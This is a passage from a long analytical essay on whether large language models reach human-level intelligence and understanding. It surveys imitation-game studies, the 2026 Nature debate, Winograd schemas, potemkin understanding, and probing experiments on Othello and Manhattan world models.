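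An independent test in Finland addressed the objection that researchers had written the winning persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human participants received and had it write its own role prompt. They expected it to fail because Finnish is scarce in training data, everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language, and earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis struggled to pass as majority Finns in a similar game. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

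The model met Segersven and Henttonen's preregistered criterion that judges' accuracy not differ significantly from chance. But there were only 36 verdicts, and a rough calculation from the published figures shows that they are also compatible with judges being right about two times in three. The judges' reasons are more informative. Those who relied on language, particularly on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, were wrong more often than right. Those who probed for known limits of LLMs did better, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

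Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game measures whether a player can pass as a member of a particular community, and that the result depends on the judges as well as the player. They think passing takes more competence than critics such as Searle acknowledge. They cite a test with rock climbers, in which an LLM knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

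### The argument in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, answers yes, with the subtitle "The evidence is clear". It gives the imitation game a smaller role. The four academics who wrote it, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test study) and David Danks, work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science.

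The 2026 Nature article starts from what it calls a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs *breadth*, or abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and *depth*, or strong performance within those domains. The article counts a person as generally intelligent but not a pocket calculator, however well it calculates. It accepts that any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary.

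Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the commentary, lists four things that they remove from the definition:

- perfection, because even experts make mistakes in their own fields
- universality, because nobody can do every cognitive task
- similarity to humans, because the human brain is only one way to build an intelligent system
- superintelligence, because people have general intelligence without exceeding human ability

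The remaining comparison is with individual people. Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." In the discussion of *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one participant complained that this baseline is too convenient. Because no one person masters both number theory and physics, AI need not match the specialists in both, even though it has far more data, memory and energy than any person. The complaint would matter if the question were how efficiently a system uses its resources, but those resources are irrelevant if the question is only whether the system performs as well as a person.

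Chen, Belkin and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The *Turing-test* tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The *expert* tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The *superhuman* tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say the best LLMs have reached the expert tier, and that the superhuman tier can't be required for general intelligence, because very few people reach it.

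They get from this evidence to intelligence by *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain what we observe. According to the passages in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, another philosophy blog, they point out that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from what people say and do, and we usually need less evidence than LLMs have already given. In outline, the argument is:

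1. When a person's behaviour shows enough breadth and depth, general intelligence is the best explanation of it.
2. The same behaviour supports the same conclusion about a machine, unless there is a relevant difference between the machine and a person.
3. LLMs show such behaviour, and there is no relevant difference.
4. Therefore LLMs have general intelligence.

Much of the commentary argues that various differences between LLMs and people are irrelevant. Some critics say that LLMs have no **world model**. Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer that having one requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. This replaces a requirement about a system's internals with one about its behaviour. By their definition, the LOOK-UP table described earlier has a small world model, because it can give the distance an object would have fallen in three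 seconds instead of two.

On **embodiment**, they say people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on his ability to move. On **agency**, they grant that LLMs do not form goals of their own or act unprompted, but say an LLM could still be intelligent, like an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers only when asked. On **learning efficiency**, they accept that children learn concepts from far fewer examples than LLMs need, but reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who reached it in a year.

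The chess comparison works only if intelligence is a level of skill. If it is the ability to acquire skills, the player who took one year has more of it, at least for chess. Zhang and colleagues regard learning from mistakes as the main difference between people and AI, so they could accept everything in the answer and still deny that LLMs are close to human understanding.

### A machine that looks up its answers

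In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that the definition fails at once, citing a thought experiment Ned Block published in 1981. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything an interrogator could type in a conversation of limited length, given everything typed so far. It would only need to find the conversation in its memory and print the next line. The machine could do anything a person can do through a keyboard, but Maudlin says nobody would call it intelligent; the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote its replies.

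Nobody could build this machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that size doesn't matter, because the example is about concepts. If one system could produce the right behaviour without intelligence, intelligence can't simply consist of producing that behaviour.

He is right about that, and the example defeats any definition on which success at human tasks constitutes intelligence. It is a weaker objection to an inference to the best explanation, because the explanation of an LLM's behaviour has to be something that could actually be happening. An LLM is far too small to contain the table, so it must produce its answers some other way. Maudlin says LLMs now prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good output without being bigger than the universe. That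 assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he and the Nature authors disagree about.

Maudlin's better argument is that an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including what kind of thing we are dealing with. In a grocery store we can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in another person because we already know that other people produce it in roughly the way we do. LLMs did not grow up or go to school, and large teams of engineers built them to produce such output. Maudlin thinks taking this into account is proper reasoning, not bias.

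This directly challenges the second step of the argument. It shows that we need more evidence for intelligence in an LLM than in a person, but not that no amount would be enough. We could get more evidence about the apple by cutting it open or planting its seeds. When asked whether very good results alone could ever persuade him, Maudlin said no, but his reason was again the look-up table, and we know LLMs are not look-up tables.

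### Which tasks count as cognitive

Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, notes that the commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismisses an appeal to human abilities as "anthropocentric bias" when embodiment comes up. A disembodied alien might be intelligent, he says, but it would lack some core human abilities, such as motor control, so it would not have general intelligence as the commentary defines it.

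Chen, Belkin and colleagues could reply that their definition covers only "almost all" tasks and only "cognitive" ones. They do say that motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence. But then their result depends on which tasks count as cognitive, and they need a reason to include proving a theorem and exclude threading a needle. In a related complaint, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) points out in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that "cognitive" commonly means "requiring intelligence", and that the definition is circular if the word is used in that sense.

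Will Conner, another participant at Daily Nous, thinks the commentary answers a weak version of the case for embodiment. As he understands it, few experts think a human body is essential. Their concern is that a generally intelligent system has to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking did this all his life, so his example doesn't answer that concern. An LLM that runs code, reads the error message and tries again also does this to some extent, so this version of the objection is a matter of degree, and researchers can test it.

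The dispute about agency has a similar structure. A participant at Leiter Reports argues that generality includes coping with open-ended situations, where nobody has specified a task and the system must decide what is worth doing. The participant adds that if a user always makes that decision, the general intelligence belongs to the user. Someone else replies that LLMs already set themselves subgoals while solving problems, and that companies have commercial and safety reasons to keep their products from forming larger goals. Those reasons explain why the products might lack this ability, but products that lack it would still fail a test for it.

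A short blog post, *Turing cycles*, suggests that the question is flawed because human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. The post also criticises the commentary for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term that many people use for something close to superintelligence. Readers who use the term that way will think the commentary claims much more than it does.

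### Good scores and reliable ability

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version online. In the abstract of their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, they accuse those who say AGI has arrived of confusing performance on individual, often well-known tasks with intelligence as a whole. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they make two separate arguments and reject behaviour as the standard in only one of them.

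One can accept behaviour as the standard and still argue that LLMs behave less well than their scores suggest. Companies can train systems on test questions or close imitations of them, and the scores then overstate how well the systems will do elsewhere. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models still answered correctly after researchers removed essential information from the questions, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A model that can answer without the essential information is probably relying on something other than the patient's condition.

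If LLMs are generally this brittle, they lack the depth that the commentary requires, which would refute the third step of the argument without any appeal to what happens inside them. How brittle they are is an empirical question, and the answer changes as the models do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues were judging the systems of early 2026. They also write that LLMs struggle with long tasks and that LLMs' proofs of open mathematical problems mostly recombine known techniques.

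Several participants at Leiter Reports make a stronger claim, that LLMs can only interpolate between examples in their training data and so must fail on anything really new. One reply cites work by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and colleagues on why interpolation is hard even to define. An LLM represents text in a space with so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the region its training examples cover, so by the usual mathematical definition it is almost always extrapolating. The claim therefore doesn't prove that LLMs must fail on new problems, though the reply doesn't show which ones they can solve.

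Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, points to a more specific weakness. He says legal scholars have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes have reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions, and LLMs learn from those opinions. Another participant replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That may be an adequate defence of the claim about intelligence, but it still leaves a gap in understanding, because someone who doesn't know why judges decide as they do doesn't fully understand courts.

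Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour is the wrong standard, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including ones they had never seen. Few would conclude that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but they used different criteria, and when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while LLMs gave confident answers.

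Both examples still rely on behaviour as evidence. We doubt the pigeons' understanding because we expect them to fail at other tasks involving people, and those failures would be behaviour too. The LLMs' overconfidence was visible in what they wrote. Both examples are good reasons to test a system more widely and to score its confidence as well as its final answers, which is compatible with the commentary's position.

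### Whether a known mechanism explains the behaviour away

In a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between LLMs and people. Vannacci says that Chen, Belkin and colleagues treat both as black boxes to be judged by their outputs, when only the human mind is one. We have no full account of how the mind produces behaviour, and we got the concept of intelligence from humans. But we built LLMs, and we know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks that this explains what they do, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation.

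This argument is weak because "predicting text" describes what developers train LLMs to do, not how a trained LLM does it. Evolution favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce, but that doesn't explain how someone proves a theorem, or show that they did it without understanding. Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article that researchers "do not understand why we were successful" and have no detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged.

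Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but that establishing it would require behaviour that the system's known mechanism could not fully account for. A further problem with this proposed test is that a complete description of any machine's mechanism accounts for everything the machine does. If the test were applied fairly, no machine that we fully understood could pass it, and people would fail it too once neuroscience was complete.

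Feser compares the commentary's argument to that of a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that he has found some. Pyrite also fits that definition, so meeting it doesn't show that he has found gold. Similarly, Feser says, a definition that lists abilities can't distinguish intelligence from a good simulation of it. He thinks that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. Skill in mathematics or language, in his view, follows from intelligence but isn't part of it.

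Feser also denies that we need to weigh rival explanations. When the magicians Penn and Teller perform, we don't ask whether real magic would best explain what we see, because we know they use sleight of hand, which produces only the appearance of magic. Feser says we likewise know that computers produce only the appearance of intelligence, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meaning.

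The comparison assumes that computation only imitates intelligence, as sleight of hand only imitates magic. Feser bases this on Searle's distinction between syntax and semantics, so his case is no stronger than the Chinese room argument. He adds that AI's mistakes sometimes reveal that it doesn't understand, but that correcting them would only make the simulation more convincing. On that view, no success could count as evidence that AI understands.

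### The distance, and the premise behind it

In the imitation game, LLMs with a suitable prompt have reached the human level in text conversations of five to fifteen minutes with ordinary judges. They have also reached it by the commentary's standard, and the only tier still above them is one that almost no human reaches. Critics who accept behaviour as the standard but doubt the scores would put LLMs some way short of the human level, by an amount that further testing could establish, whereas Feser holds that testing can't establish a distance at all.

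The commentary's conclusion depends mainly on the premise that the same behaviour supports the same conclusion about a machine as about a person. Dropping perfection and superintelligence from the definition is easy to defend, since people have neither, but it strengthens the case for LLMs only if their successes show the same abilities that a person's would.

The premise is safer for some conclusions than for others. If an LLM solves olympiad problems it has not seen before, it can solve problems of that kind, whatever is going on inside it. But this does not show whether it would notice when a simple question makes no sense. Mitchell and Krakauer's point about psychological tests implies that researchers have to test that ability too.

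## When correct answers do not show grasp of a concept

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he thought no machine could pass without understanding what it read. Machines passed it within about ten years. Some of the people who built the test then concluded that passing it did not show understanding, and their reasons apply to many of the tests that researchers now give to LLMs.

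### The Winograd schemas

The test consists of *Winograd schemas*, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a reader apparently has to know that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

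Levesque thought this would be harder to cheat than the Turing test and much easier to score. As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, the examiner shows the machine only one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A crude rule, such as choosing the noun nearest to the pronoun, is right for one sentence and wrong for its twin, so on average it scores 50%, no better than guessing. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a machine could solve by word association. This excludes a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. People mostly score between 90% and 96% on sets of this kind, though one study found 86.5%.

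In the only competition, held in 2016, the best program got 58% of a set of similar pronoun problems right. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the standard set of 273 sentences without extra training on schemas. Melanie Mitchell reports in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* that by 2021 language models had reached about 97%, roughly the human score, on the version in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

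Neither Mitchell nor Kocijan and colleagues accepted this as understanding. One reason is that word associations could still solve some of the sentences. Mitchell's example is "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", with "slower" replacing "faster" in the twin sentence. A model can get both right just by associating sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness.

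This shortcut alone can't explain much of GPT-3's score. Researchers who checked the standard set found 37 sentences that a program could solve using simple associations. If it got all 37 right and guessed on the other 236, it would average about 57%. Sceptics therefore have to suppose that the models also used subtler patterns, which are harder to find and rule out.

WinoGrande, a larger set of about 44,000 sentences, was an attempt to rule them out. Its makers used a simple AI system to discard sentences that were too easy to solve. Models did much worse on the remaining sentences at first, but soon reached about 91% accuracy, compared with 94% for people. However, the filter had often discarded one sentence of a pair and kept the other, which removed the safeguard in Levesque's design. According to Quanta Magazine, models were much less accurate than people in a follow-up study that used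 only complete pairs and required both answers to be right. Kocijan and colleagues add that models often chose the right noun but could not pick the correct explanation for it.

"The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" argues that the basic mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, any program that can do the same must also be using common sense. In a 2011 email to Ernest Davis, a co-author of the paper, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned that the challenge would attract clever methods that could solve Winograd schemas and do nothing else.

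The results on complete pairs and on explanations were new evidence that the models of that time lacked something people have. Such evidence matters because it's fair to be suspicious when people reject a test only after a machine has passed it. Kocijan and colleagues' 2022 complaint that language models often gave nonsensical answers is weak evidence about current models, but their point about inferring an ability from a test score applies to any model.

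### What a test assumes about the person taking it

Psychologists call a test *valid* if it measures what its makers intend. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several things to check when a test is meant to measure a quality nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. The tasks should cover all the important parts of the quality. The scores should predict future performance, and they should agree with scores on other tests of the same quality but not with scores on tests of different qualities.

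Researchers have made such checks for many human tests, but they made them on people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that validating a test requires a representative sample of the people it is for. *Position* (2025), which calls for new tests designed for AI, argues that a score on a human test gets its meaning from statistical models fitted to a human population, and that this meaning may not carry over to anything outside that population. This applies to school exams and to the test batteries psychologists use to measure human abilities.

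One assumption behind these tests, Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, is that nobody has memorised a large part of the internet. As evidence that this matters, she notes that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. She also cites a network that was highly accurate at detecting malignant skin lesions in photographs, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them. A medical student probably wouldn't rely on the ruler, so an exam for medical students doesn't need to check for that.

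### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this worry into a precise condition. They note that a concept such as "haiku" has endless examples, yet a teacher can find out with a few questions whether a student understands it. They think this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

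Let 𝒳 be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function f: 𝒳 → {0, 1} that assigns 1 to text that is valid under that interpretation and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones.

A **keystone set** S is a minimal set of texts such that if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*. A person who answers correctly for every text in the keystone set must have the right concept, because no human misunderstanding would produce those answers.

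As a simplified example, suppose the only mistake people ever made about haikus was thinking that they have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern. We could then test someone with a single question, by showing them a 5-7-5 poem and asking whether it is a haiku. Only a person with the right concept would say yes. But a machine that accepts both 5-7-5 poems and any three-line poem about a frog would also say yes, even though it has the wrong concept. The question doesn't reveal the machine's mistake because it was designed to detect only the mistake people make.

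Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to look prosperous from a distance. A model has it if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in a keystone set but f ≠ f\*. Keystone tests are valid for LLMs when F_l, the set of interpretations that LLMs can have, equals F_h. The argument needs slightly less than equality. It would be enough for every misunderstanding in F_l to be in F_h as well, even if LLMs never make some of the mistakes that people make.

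Even when this condition fails, an LLM that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. But we can no longer conclude from its score, as we would from a student's, that it can also use the concepts outside the exam.

### Explaining a concept and using it

To test whether LLMs have misunderstandings that people never have, Mancoridis and colleagues used the ability to define a concept as the keystone and checked whether models that passed could also use the concept. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases.

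One of their examples is the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme clearly and correctly. When it had to write text that followed the scheme, it supplied words that did not rhyme, though it seemed to recognise this when asked. No single misunderstanding accounts for all three answers, because a person who misunderstood ABAB would have explained it wrongly, and a person who misunderstood rhyme would have thought that the words rhymed.

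The benchmark tested the use of a concept in three ways. In classification, the model had to say whether something was an example of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics PhD students and Reddit posts that psychologists had checked for biases. In generation, the model had to produce an example under extra constraints, such as writing about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, it had to turn something into an example or a non-example, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

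The models correctly defined the concepts in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%). For the concepts they defined correctly, they still got about 27% of the classification questions wrong and failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on questions with two possible answers, so that 1 means no better than guessing. This gives the paper's headline figure of 0.55 for classification. The doubling is a legitimate way to correct for lucky guesses, but readers could easily misread 0.55 as meaning that the models were wrong more than half the time. The table shows results without the doubling and includes two further tests, described below.

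| Test | Published rate | Actual share of errors or disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |
| Rejecting or accepting its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Gemini 2.0 failed every game-theory generation task, yet misclassified only 18% of the game-theory examples. On psychological biases, Claude 3.5 generated and edited examples without a mistake but misclassified 31% of the Reddit posts.

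Some of these failures probably reflect the tasks rather than a poor grasp of the concepts. In one game-theory task, a model had to construct a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. Someone could understand that definition and still make a mistake in choosing numbers that met all the requirements. For the Reddit posts, the correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists, so a model could be marked wrong even when one of them agreed with it.

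### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether each one was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 about 30%, and on game theory Claude 3.5 was no more consistent than chance.

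These contradictions don't fit the formal definition of potemkin understanding well. An interpretation gives each piece of text one value, so a model that both accepts and rejects the same poem doesn't have an interpretation to compare with f\*. In such cases, the model may have no settled concept rather than a strange one.

The contradictions were already rare in models trained to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself in under 2% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 2%. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of its editing tasks wrong, tied with Qwen2-VL for the worst result of the seven models.

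Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human graders. After a model answers an exam question correctly, it writes and answers five more questions on the same concept. It then grades those answers, along with versions in which it has deliberately introduced a mistake. Its grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time.

In one case, Claude knew what second cousins were and wrote a question about a family reunion where someone says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." Claude correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but did not agree with that answer when grading it. Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases because a grader who understood the concept would have got the grade right. They call the 31% a lower bound because their method misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. The figure is a lower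 bound on misunderstanding only if every wrong grade reflects a misunderstanding, and some could be slips.

### Whether people would do better

People also state rules they can't apply. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams, so a correct definition may not prove understanding even in a person. This is a serious problem for the argument, because if some people can define a haiku but not write one, the definition was never a keystone, and an LLM that does the same is making a mistake that people make too.

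Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They ran a simulation in which a model had to both define the concept and classify several examples correctly to pass. With this stricter requirement, results on ten further questions were only modestly better. So the gap doesn't arise just because a definition is too easy a test, at least for the models they studied.

The researchers did not give the tasks to people. They say that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, and they support this with some striking examples. They chose the examples for that reason, so the list can't show how common such mistakes are. The LessWrong post includes a guess that people would do better than the models, with an error rate that is "probably not 20-30%". That range comes from halving all the published rates, but the rates for generation and editing had not been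 doubled, so halving them makes the models' error rates look too low. If the guess about people is right, the real gap is larger than the post suggests.

Another objection accepts that the models fail but denies that this shows they lack the concept. Linguists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. A tired person makes grammatical mistakes without forgetting the grammar. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the distinction to LLMs, which may fail because a task makes demands beyond grasping the concept or because of how they process text. LLMs receive words as numbered chunks, not as letters or sounds, which could make rhyming hard even for a model that knows what a rhyme is.

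This defence can be tested by removing the extra demands. If they cause the failures, the failures should stop. A model that still breaks the ABAB scheme with a rhyming dictionary and plenty of time to check its work would be much harder to excuse. Defenders who excused that too would be treating competence as something no behaviour could disprove.

### Evidence from later models

All seven models in the benchmark date from 2024 or early 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on the leading models of 2026. Results from more recent studies of related questions are mixed.

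*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot definitions that researchers had falsified. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detected about 96% of them, whether or not it reasoned at length first. Its explanations were almost always correct when it did, but without lengthy reasoning it sometimes reached the right verdict for faulty reasons. Marking only the verdicts would have hidden this difference. If a correct explanation had also been required, every model would have scored lower, though most would still have done well. However, recognising a false definition is closer to defining a concept than to using it.

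*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) more directly compares describing a strategy with carrying it out, using a game where competitors choose positions in a market. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, described a correct strategy about 30% of the time under standard conditions but never carried one out. In the best of five conditions, the newer GPT-5-mini carried out correct strategies as often as it described them, though only 26% of the time. The results show that the gap varies between models, but they come from small models in a single game, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is in the strongest models.

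Others have found that models rely on remembered solutions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) gave eleven leading models slightly altered versions of well-known puzzles, and the models rarely adjusted their reasoning to fit the change. In a study that Mitchell describes in The Yale Review, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is still 190, but such details made several models much less accurate. A person who could solve the original problem might be distracted too, but would probably still be able to add.

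There is also evidence that models do grasp some concepts. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) argues that having a concept means responding to differences that matter and ignoring those that don't. It tested LLMs on applying rules, where wording and purpose can conflict. For example, if a restaurant bans dogs to keep the place quiet, a silent guide dog would break the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose. Across five experiments with 13 LLMs, the models responded to both wording and purpose, even when the researchers rephrased the cases and changed the instructions. One would expect this from a model that can use the concept of a rule, and it is hard to explain by memorised definitions.

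Zhang Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that LLMs can state principles they fail to apply because they are built with separate internal pathways for the two. Training also seems to matter a lot, since the gap varies widely among models with the same basic design, and self-contradiction nearly disappears in some models trained to reason.

### One model at two distances

On an ability-based account, the distance to the human level depends on which abilities we count. If a model only has to define concepts correctly, the models of early 2025 were already close. GPT-4o did much worse when it also had to use the concepts it defined. It got about 27% of classification questions wrong, along with 38% of generation tasks and 35% of editing tasks.

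Someone who wants a concept explained may reasonably care mostly about the definitions, while someone who wants a sonnet checked or a contract applied to a new case needs the model to use the concepts. To say how far GPT-4o was from human level at using concepts, we need to know how people would have done. If people who can define these concepts fail 10% of the editing tasks, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points behind them, but if they fail 30%, it was only 5 points behind.

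## Whether models represent how the world works

On a model-based account, understanding depends on whether a system has an internal representation of how something works. Correct answers can only suggest that it does, unless one accepts Chen, Belkin and colleagues' view that answering what-if questions is all a world model requires. Researchers can also look for the representation inside the system.

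Researchers have three main methods for testing whether a model represents how the world works. A probe reads information from a network's internal numbers. An intervention changes those numbers to test whether the output changes to match. A coherence test uses only outputs, and checks whether many of them could come from one consistent picture of the world. The clearest results come from small networks trained on a single subject, because researchers then know exactly what a correct world model would contain.

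### A board that researchers can read and alter

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on the move lists of 20 million randomly generated Othello games. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not simply memorised games, they trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the new copy's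 top choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to infer a fact from these numbers, such as whether square E6 is empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates **w** · **x** + b, where **x** is the list of activations and **w** and b are learned. If the result is positive, the probe predicts that the fact holds.

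Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while more flexible probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same kind of flexible probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network, so it wasn't just computing the board from the moves by itself. Training must have put information about the board into the activations in a form the probe could use.

The network might still have ignored that information when choosing moves, so Li and colleagues altered it. Suppose the probe reported a white disc on E6. They changed the activations in small steps,

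x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

until the probe reported a black disc there instead. L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of each step. The network's weights stayed the same. The researchers had to repeat the change at each later layer, because those layers partly restored the original board.

If the network uses its representation of the board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on E6. In 1,000 cases, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. Its predictions from before the change contained an average of 2.68 errors when scored against the altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the best evidence in the study, because no game in the training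 data could have contained such a board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same network and found that the representation was simpler than it had looked. Linear probes read almost every square correctly when trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", as Beckmann and Queloz explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). The network predicts a move for black on one turn and for white on the next, so the pattern for "mine" stands for a different colour each time, and a linear probe can't use it to detect black consistently. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to larger and more recent language models, which formed very similar representations.

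Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares the network to a climate model. An expert could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers, but nobody would say the model understands jet streams. They reply that the network stores the board in a simple format that seems to mirror the board's layout, and that changing the stored board changes the network's moves. The last point doesn't distinguish the network from a climate model, since changing the winds in a climate model also changes its forecast. The simple format is a real difference, but it shouldn't persuade someone who thinks understanding takes more than a working representation.

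### Good directions from an impossible map

Choosing a legal next move is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a column is rarely full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

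They therefore test longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same situation, the model should accept the same continuations after both. Their compression score is the share of cases in which it does. If two sequences lead to different situations, the model should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. They call this distinction and measure it with precision, the share of the model's differences that are real, and recall, the share of the real differences that the model finds.

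Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between such points on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. (A third, trained on shortest routes with some noise added, behaved much like the first.)

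| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction, precision | 35% | 99% |
| Distinction, recall | 20% | 100% |
| Valid route, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid route, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 66% | 100% |
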